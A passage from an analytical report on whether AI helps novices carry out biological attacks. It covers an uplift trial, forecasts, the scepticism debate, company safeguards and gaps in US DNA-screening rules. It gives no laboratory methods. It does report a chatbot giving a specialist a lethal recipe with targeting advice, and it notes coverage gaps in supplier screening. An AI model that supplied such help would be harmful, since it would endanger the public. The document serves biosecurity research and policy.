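| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without it succeeded at all three core tasks, which was the main measure. Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. The result is good evidence against a very large effect but provides little evidence about a moderate one. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

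The low completion rates caused this problem. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. To get more information from the data, they fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit, though the estimated chance of some benefit is about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason to trust it less than the main measure.

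In the same model, AI increases the chance of completing the whole core sequence by a factor of 1.32. Cubing the 1.42 would give a factor of nearly three for completing three tasks, but that calculation assumes success at each task was independent. It was far from independent, presumably because people who succeeded at one task often succeeded at the others, and because participants had to finish growing cells before they could attempt the virus.

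There were clearer signs that AI helped with speed and partial progress. People with AI finished the cell task about six days sooner on average, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. This could matter for an attacker who has years rather than eight weeks, but it could matter very little if most people fail at the remaining steps anyway.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Unlike a real attacker, participants got a laboratory and supplies for free, worked on separate and partly simplified tasks, and had no reason to hide. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to AI never uploaded a photograph of their work. Righetti, who helped lead the trial, writes in a post for the AI-testing non-profit METR (2026) that we don't yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate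 AI's effect in the real world.

### Who predicted the trial best

Before anyone outside the team knew the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its 77 respondents to predict the share of each group that would complete all three core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | AI and internet | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
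| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. The virologists, who know this work best, were furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the basics are for a beginner. The superforecasters' estimate for the internet-only group was close to the actual rate, but they expected AI to double the success rate.

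Which group forecast better depends on the measure. The virologists came closer than the superforecasters on uplift, the ratio in the last column. Their 1.3 nearly matches the trial's later statistical estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks. A ratio of two medians is a rough measure, and with 17 virologists this could easily be luck. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. But a forecast of AI risk needs an estimate of uplift, and the trial gives no good reason to think that superforecasters judge uplift better than specialists do.

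The respondents who predicted the trial most accurately gave slightly lower estimates of epidemic risk. The institute used 12 questions about the trial to identify the 15 most accurate, whose median estimate for an outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all respondents. These 15 still disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers running from 0.01% to 0.725%. Ten of them were superforecasters and none were virologists. Williams found in the XPT that superforecasters tend to give lower estimates of biological risk, so the lower median may reflect who was in the group rather than what they understood about laboratories.

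The results changed the forecasts only modestly, even though respondents had expected a 27% success rate with AI and learned that it was 5%. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of epidemic risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Such a small change would be reasonable if they thought that novices were never the main danger, or that newer AI models would soon do better.

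The institute also asked respondents to estimate the risk if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found more uplift. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold uplift, the median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Righetti's model is more sensitive, since elevenfold growth in the number of capable people multiplies the risk by seven, but it also assumes help with planning and more people willing to try. These estimates of how skill turns into risk come entirely from judgment, and a laboratory trial can't check them. Forecasters in other areas of AI risk have the same difficulty. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists as an open question whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much an AI capability helps with a given step of a cyberattack.

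### Why test scores and laboratory results diverge

METR notes that by the time of the trial, o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. The novices could use o3, but it made no measurable difference to the main result. The simplest explanation is that laboratory work takes practice. Keeping cells free of contamination is hard to learn by reading, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube, where they could watch somebody do it, as more helpful than any single AI model.

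But novices using AI also do much worse than AI alone on tasks that involve no hands-on work. Hindustan Times reports that biology novices with AI models scored 28% on the virology test, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. A novice who copied the answers of one of those models would have roughly doubled their score. Experts wrote the test questions in technical language and included the relevant details. A novice has to work out what to ask and which details matter, and then notice when an answer is wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the newspaper that the models often gave plausible but wrong answers.

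AI does seem to help novices a good deal with computer-based work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The laboratory estimate of 1.42 is about a third of that. The first figure measures accuracy on questions and the second measures completion of physical tasks, but the gap suggests that test results overstate what a novice could do with AI at a laboratory bench. According to the review, people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. If so, a trial limited to novices could miss the people AI helps most.

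In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the trial and attributed some of the failures to the AI rather than to the novices' hands-on work. They reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for the DNA task. The original paper had credited 56 of the 77 people in the AI group with choosing the right materials. Since only 12 finished the task, hands-on work looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered several materials, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their last attempt with a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was 12 out of 29 (41%), not 12 out of 56 (21%).

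The 41% probably overstates how well novices as a whole would do, because those who chose correctly may also have been the more careful workers. Even so, choosing the materials was a problem that a computer could have solved, and the AI models often gave bad advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, so they expect that a new trial could find more uplift. This argument is stronger than pointing to rising test scores, because it rests on particular errors that held people back and that newer models avoid. It still doesn't show how many of those people would then have failed at the next step.

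Better tests could close part of the gap. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. OpenAI says earlier tests relied on charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may leave out the ambiguity of ordinary results. Such a test measures whether an AI model can interpret a failed experiment, but not whether a novice would think to show the model the results.

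Another trial would provide the most direct evidence, but the last one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. AI companies released four new leading models while it was running. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year, with separate ones for experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has already predicted the results of a repeat, with a median forecast that 7% of novices would complete the core tasks with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The panel made these forecasts after seeing the 2025 result, which it had overestimated by a factor of five. Half of the answers for 2026 fell between 6% and 7.5%, which is a narrow range given that error and that an earlier panel had underestimated AI's progress in this field by more than five years.

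## Whether biological misuse receives less attention than its severity warrants

The specialists' median estimate for 2028 is a 0.3% annual chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. That means at least 300 expected deaths a year, and the figure could be much higher because an epidemic might kill millions. Some experts think this risk gets too little attention and others think it gets too much, but they may partly be judging different people's attention. The heads of AI companies discuss biological misuse a great deal, while the US Congress still hasn't passed a law that makes every DNA supplier check its orders.

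### What it would mean to overlook a risk

An audience overlooks a risk if it pays little attention to it relative to the expected harm. Attention could mean a place in a survey ranking, money, staff, rules or news coverage, and an audience may be generous with one and stingy with another. For something countable, such as money, a simple ratio expresses the idea:

*R* = (the risk's share of the audience's attention) / (the risk's share of expected harm)

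Both shares are calculated across all the dangers that the audience deals with. If a foundation spends 10% of its grants on biological misuse and the risk makes up 25% of the expected harm, *R* is 10/25, or 0.4, which suggests neglect. An *R* well above 1 suggests too much attention.

The second share is very uncertain. In the XPT, superforecasters and biorisk experts gave different probabilities that engineered pathogens would cause a catastrophe or extinction by 2100. The table shows the expected deaths these probabilities imply, counting a catastrophe as 800 million deaths (the minimum) and extinction as 8 billion. The last column compares each total with the expected deaths implied by the superforecasters' figures for AI (44 million) and nuclear weapons (37 million).

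| Whose estimate for engineered pathogens | Expected deaths by 2100 | Share of the three risks |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7 million | 8% |
| Biorisk experts | 96 million | 54% |

If a funder spent 20% of its budget for these three risks on engineered pathogens, that would be two and a half times their share of the risk by the first estimate, but little more than a third of their share by the second. So people who agree about how money is spent can still disagree about whether a risk is neglected. The higher estimate rests on the answers of only seven experts, and both estimates include attacks made without AI.

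An *R* of 1 isn't necessarily the best policy, because attention is useful only if it prevents harm. A risk may already get its full share of attention while a cheap and effective measure remains undone. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, specialists estimated that safeguards would cut the annual risk of an epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI could help half of non-experts make influenza virus. That would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year. At about $8 million per death, the value implied by Righetti's full report, the safeguards would be worth roughly $7 billion a year worldwide. If the specialists overestimated the benefit tenfold, the safeguards would still be worth about $700 million a year.

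### Why people might neglect it

People notice frequent harms more easily than rare ones. Deepfakes and hacking are often in the news, whereas nobody has seen an AI-enabled pandemic. This probably matters most when people answer without a list. In one survey that used an open question, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern. But rare dangers can also be memorable. Participants in a study by Slovic and colleagues greatly overestimated deaths from botulism and tornadoes, and anyone who lived through COVID-19 can easily picture a pandemic. In ESPAI, which included an item about engineered viruses, about seven in ten AI researchers expressed serious concern about them, so failing to think of the risk can't explain much of a low ranking in a survey that names it.

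Forecasters also have no mass-casualty attack to base an estimate on. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and injured 17. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had its own laboratories, sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993 without killing anyone. Williams reports that no biological weapon is suspected of having killed 100,000 people, and that most XPT forecasters counted only past events that would have met a question's criteria. They therefore started from zero for most questions about biological weapons. The exception was state attacks with at least 1,000 deaths, for which they usually counted Japan's use of such weapons against China in the Second World War.

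Starting from zero can easily lead people to estimates that are too low. If the annual risk of an attack that kills 100,000 people had been constant for the past 80 years, the chance of seeing no such attack would have been 92% at a risk of 0.1% a year, 79% at 0.3%, and 30% at 1.5%. The record is therefore almost no help in choosing between the first two rates, though it is some evidence against the third. It also comes almost entirely from a world without capable AI systems, so it can't rule out a higher risk in future.

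Biological misuse may also receive less attention because nobody is clearly in charge of preventing it. An AI company can block a dangerous question but doesn't see what its users order from a DNA supplier, and the supplier doesn't see what they asked the AI. RAND (2026), an American think tank, describes today's safeguards as "fragmented across companies, governments and countries". It recommends nine measures, including detection systems that combine warning signs that look harmless separately. It also points out that no single company, agency or country could build the shared infrastructure these measures need.

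This explains poor coordination better than it explains a lack of concern, since gaps between institutions can persist even when a subject attracts many meetings and reports. Many organisations now work where the two fields overlap. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 meeting at which experts from AI, biology and policy discussed gaps in how their fields identify threats, particularly deliberate misuse. In July 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its biodefence plan (*An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense*, 2026).

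Finally, information hazards limit what experts can discuss in public, which is why the XPT's organisers kept their most hazardous pathogen questions out of the main tournament. Secrecy is also part of the defence. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's four goals for 2030. One is to preserve enough uncertainty that an attacker can't easily identify which DNA suppliers might let an order through. That is sensible, but it also makes the protection harder for outsiders to assess.

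Secrecy can also increase concern, because officials may hear alarming claims in private that other experts cannot challenge. TIME describes a briefing on AI-enabled pandemics in which the biosecurity specialist Rocco Casagrande told government officials that a chatbot had given him a lethal recipe and advice about weather and targets. The briefing made a strong impression, which may have been justified, but it is weaker evidence than a test that others can repeat. Information hazards therefore make estimates less reliable, but not necessarily too low.

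### Why dread predicts the opposite

Research on dread gives a reason to expect biological misuse to receive too much attention. Slovic and colleagues asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power first, while experts in risk assessment ranked it 20th. People's sense of danger depended on more than annual deaths. Hazards seemed worse if they were hard to control, unfamiliar or capable of killing many people at once. An engineered virus has all three traits, and it is also invisible and contagious.

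The students and League members ranked nuclear power first although they expected it to cause very few deaths in an ordinary year. They expected a great many in a disastrous year. Giving weight to the disastrous year is reasonable, because a rare disaster can account for nearly all of a hazard's expected deaths. Dread becomes a bias only when people's concern exceeds what their own estimates imply.

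Nobody yet knows whether this happens with biological misuse. ESPAI asked how concerned respondents were about the eleven scenarios, but not how likely they thought each one was. Williams and colleagues asked for probabilities, but not for a comparison with other risks. A survey that asked the same people for the probability, death toll and their level of concern for several risks would let researchers check whether biological misuse gets more concern than other risks with the same expected harm.

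Someone may not think of biological weapons when asked an open question about AI, but find them terrifying once they appear on a list. Biological misuse would then rank low in surveys that ask open questions and high in surveys that list the risks, even if the person's beliefs stayed the same.

### The case that the risk is overstated

Many critics of the warnings accept that AI can help someone plan a biological attack but doubt that it removes the main obstacles. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, argues that AI helps substantially with obtaining materials, but that most of the other difficult steps are physical and require equipment and practice. An attacker has to succeed at every step, so if there are seven, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing them all is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%.

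Olvera's arithmetic is correct, but it also shows why helping with only some of the steps could matter. If AI raised the chance of success at three of the seven steps to 80%, the overall chance would be 0.8³ × 0.5⁴, or 3.2%. Nearly 97% of attempts would still fail, as Olvera would expect. But about four times as many would succeed, so expected harm would rise by the same factor if the number and type of attempts stayed the same.

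The calculation also assumes that each step allows only one try. With five independent tries at each of the seven steps, the chance of completing them all would be (1 − 0.5⁵)⁷, or about 80%. That is far too optimistic for a novice, because someone who lacks the skill will probably fail again for the same reason, and repeated attempts cost money and risk discovery. The sceptics' argument therefore depends on whether AI can help people learn from their failures. In the trial with 153 novices, AI made no measurable difference to the main result, though the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

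Motive is another obstacle. In Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience give a more reassuring picture than the headlines do. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes the researcher David Manheim as saying that most people don't want to commit terrorism. The few who do rarely have the necessary expertise. This explains why attacks have been rare, but AI could raise the risk by giving more skill to the few people who are already willing.

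People have also warned since the 1980s that one new technology after another, including DNA synthesis and gene editing, would let amateurs build biological weapons. Past weapons programmes mostly struggled to build up practical skills and coordinate complicated work, even when they had the technology. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, no deliberate use of disease has had a major impact on a conflict, and most of what a chatbot could tell an attacker was already on the internet.

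The point about the internet was stronger when chatbots mostly repeated what a good search would find. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, which developed the virology test, told Transformer that there is a stark difference between getting all the information in one answer and trying, but probably failing, to find the pieces. AI models have since matched leading virologists on questions about failed experiments, which people can't answer just by looking up a recipe. The historical argument is still a good reason to be cautious about new warnings, but earlier tools did not give users personal advice.

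Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, challenge the claim that practical skill is such a barrier, and argue that safety assessments that rely on that claim may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. This shows that a determined person can sometimes manage technical work that others thought would require experience. It is weaker evidence about viruses, which have to stay infectious, and people who tried something similar and failed rarely become case studies.

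Experts who doubt that today's chatbots make much difference don't necessarily dismiss the risk. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy considers chatbots' current effect on biosecurity "relatively limited", according to enikos.gr's *New York Times*, a Greek account of an analysis in that newspaper. He is more concerned about AI models trained directly on genetic data, some of which can already design viable viruses that don't exist in nature. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* reports that quite a few scientists think current safeguards are sufficient.

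On the other side, Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, calls for layered defences before the danger becomes undeniable. RAND argues similarly, on the grounds that some safeguards will take years to build. Guerra leads RAND's work on AI and biology and was the lead author of its report, so these aren't independent opinions. The argument about timing is still persuasive. If a safeguard takes three years to build, governments have to start before they know how dangerous AI will be in three years.

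The sceptics are probably right that AI systems in 2025 gave complete novices only limited help in the laboratory. But the danger from trained people and from attacks without AI remains, so this doesn't show that biological weapons get too much attention. The sceptics' argument is more useful for choosing defences. If AI adds little, governments should spend less on AI-specific safeguards and more on vaccines, hospitals and disease surveillance, which also protect people from natural pandemics.

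### AI companies

The leading AI companies are not neglecting biological misuse, judging by their statements and the safeguards they have introduced. In July 2025, OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biological and chemical capability as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic's 2026 policy has separate thresholds for chemical and biological weapons instead of covering them only under a general category of misuse. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training.

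These ratings are evidence of attention to the risk, but they don't estimate how large it is. A company that acts because it "can't rule out" serious help may think the chance of such help is 5% or 50%. TIME suggests that companies make voluntary commitments out of both genuine concern and fear of legal liability. A warning about a model's dangers can also serve as advertising, since it implies that the model is very capable.

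In June 2026, leaders of several rival AI companies signed a joint letter asking Congress to require suppliers of synthetic DNA, and of the machines that make it, to screen orders, verify customers and keep records, so that investigators could trace an attack that got past the first check. The signatories include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, one of the letter's organisers, contains the full text and signatures.

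The letter's claims about AI are much more cautious than some of the coverage suggests. The Fortune article *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) ran under a headline about AI making bioweapons "too easy" to design and create. The signatories call the evidence about present threats "genuinely mixed", though they see a real possibility that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will erode as AI improves. They also say the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI, which helps explain why the signatories include Endy and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*.

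The letter therefore shows wide support for a particular safeguard, but not agreement that AI-enabled attacks are likely. The AI companies also gave up fairly little by signing, because the new duties would fall on DNA suppliers. The signatures of several executives at those suppliers are more impressive, although a legal requirement would help firms that already screen by imposing the same costs on their competitors.

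The answers about killer pathogens that Axios reported in July 2026 suggest that executives are at least as worried in private. To show that experts share this concern, Axios cited the Delphi study's 12% chance that dangerous capabilities would have a catastrophic outcome by 2030, and "another 12% chance" for weapons and mass harm. Both figures assume practical efforts to reduce the risks, and Axios adds that the chances exceed 20% without them.

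Both categories also cover cyberattacks, so neither figure is an estimate for pathogens alone. Axios also attributes the estimates to 272 researchers, although only 120 rated the first category and 84 the second. These numbers don't support the leaders' fear, though the leaders may well have good reasons for it.

Axios's more general article, *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, shows more clearly how broad the weapons category is, listing cyberattacks and nuclear explosives alongside chemical and biological weapons. But it still opens with a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". It also reports that the five main risks stayed above 10% with mitigations, although the panel's figure for competitive dynamics fell to 7%. Readers who rely on news coverage could easily overestimate the biological risk rather than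 neglect it.

We can't tell from company leaders' statements how much their firms spend on biological safeguards. A company could talk about pathogens constantly and still have only a few people working on those safeguards. To calculate *R* for AI companies, we would need their budgets or staff numbers for biological misuse and for other risks. We also can't generalize from a few prominent firms to all developers, some of whom release models that anyone can download and alter.

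### Governments

The criticism that biological misuse receives too little attention applies more to the US government, though only in part. Officials have recognised the danger. TIME notes that America's AI Action Plan includes defensive measures and that Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review prioritises chemical and biological defence. But the US has been slow to introduce rules on synthetic DNA, and they still do not cover the whole market.

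| Date | US measure | Whom it covers | Status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | DNA screening framework | Life scientists with federal funding | Replaced |
| January 2026 | Senate bill S. 3741 | All gene synthesis providers | Not passed |
| July 2026 | Policy on high-risk life-sciences research | Institutions with federal life-sciences funding | Issued |
| November 2026 | New DNA screening policy | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding | Fully in force from October 2027 |

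ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a US government page, describes the first of these measures and a May 2025 executive order to revise or replace it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the replacement came 15 months after the order's deadline.

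The new policy is stricter than the old one. Federally funded scientists must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who have to screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Laboratory machines that make DNA must not run any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and its eligibility for up to five years.

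Privately funded companies and individuals don't have to comply, and suppliers that serve only them have little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of an article in *Science*, reports further criticisms. The MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt worries about the policy's minimum sequence length and its restriction to federally funded researchers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that it covers only new machines, not the many already in laboratories. Endy nevertheless calls mandatory verification real progress.

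The bill described in Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* would close much of the gap by making the Secretary of Commerce require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a House bill and pass the result early in the next Congress, whereas the signatories of the June letter had asked for action in the current Congress.

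The July measure bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, unless a project passes enhanced review, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. That could reduce accidents and limit the knowledge available to an attacker, but it doesn't stop someone outside federally funded science from using an AI model to plan an attack.

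Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, identifies unusual support for screening from both parties and from industry, but also congressional gridlock and limits on the government's jurisdiction. Slow action alone doesn't prove neglect, because if Congress is slow to pass laws about every AI risk, biology's share of its attention could be normal or even high. The better argument for neglect is that Congress hasn't passed a well-understood measure that is already in front of it and has support from the industry that would be regulated.

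National rules also can't cover the whole problem. RAND finds that several safeguards become ineffective if the United States acts alone. Hopkins discusses parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt American standards to keep selling in the United States. That could spread screening faster than a treaty would, but suppliers with no American customers would have little reason to adopt it.

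### Funders and missing budgets

The new US policy gives most of the technical work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which must write standards and test screening systems. NTI notes that these duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and 王 reports that the government has not provided enough money for them. This is decent evidence that one important safeguard is underfunded. It doesn't show that governments spend too little on biological misuse overall, because they also pay for intelligence, vaccines and disease surveillance.

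It is difficult to decide which of those budgets to count. Suppose a government spends $5 billion on vaccines and hospital preparation for pandemics and $50 million on DNA screening and tests of AI models. Its spending on biological misuse is $50 million if only the specific measures count, but $5.05 billion if the general preparation is included because it would also help after an attack. The second figure is about a hundred times the first, so the choice could determine whether biological misuse appears neglected or overfunded. A fair estimate would count part of the general spending, perhaps in proportion to how much of its benefit would come from responding to deliberate attacks.

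Philanthropic funders present a similar problem. Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. These are clear goals for checking progress, but they don't measure the movement's budget. If the 90% applies only to suppliers that screen, the combined target is about 72% of suppliers, so more than a quarter could still either not screen or fail the test.

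Judging funders would require data that separate spending on biological misuse from spending on other AI risks and on natural pandemics, with a consistent rule for programmes that serve several purposes. Researchers could then compare the share each funder spends on biological misuse with a range of expected-harm estimates. Because the estimates in the XPT example are as far apart as 8% and 54%, the comparison might still settle only extreme cases, such as a funder that spends 1% or 80% on the risk.
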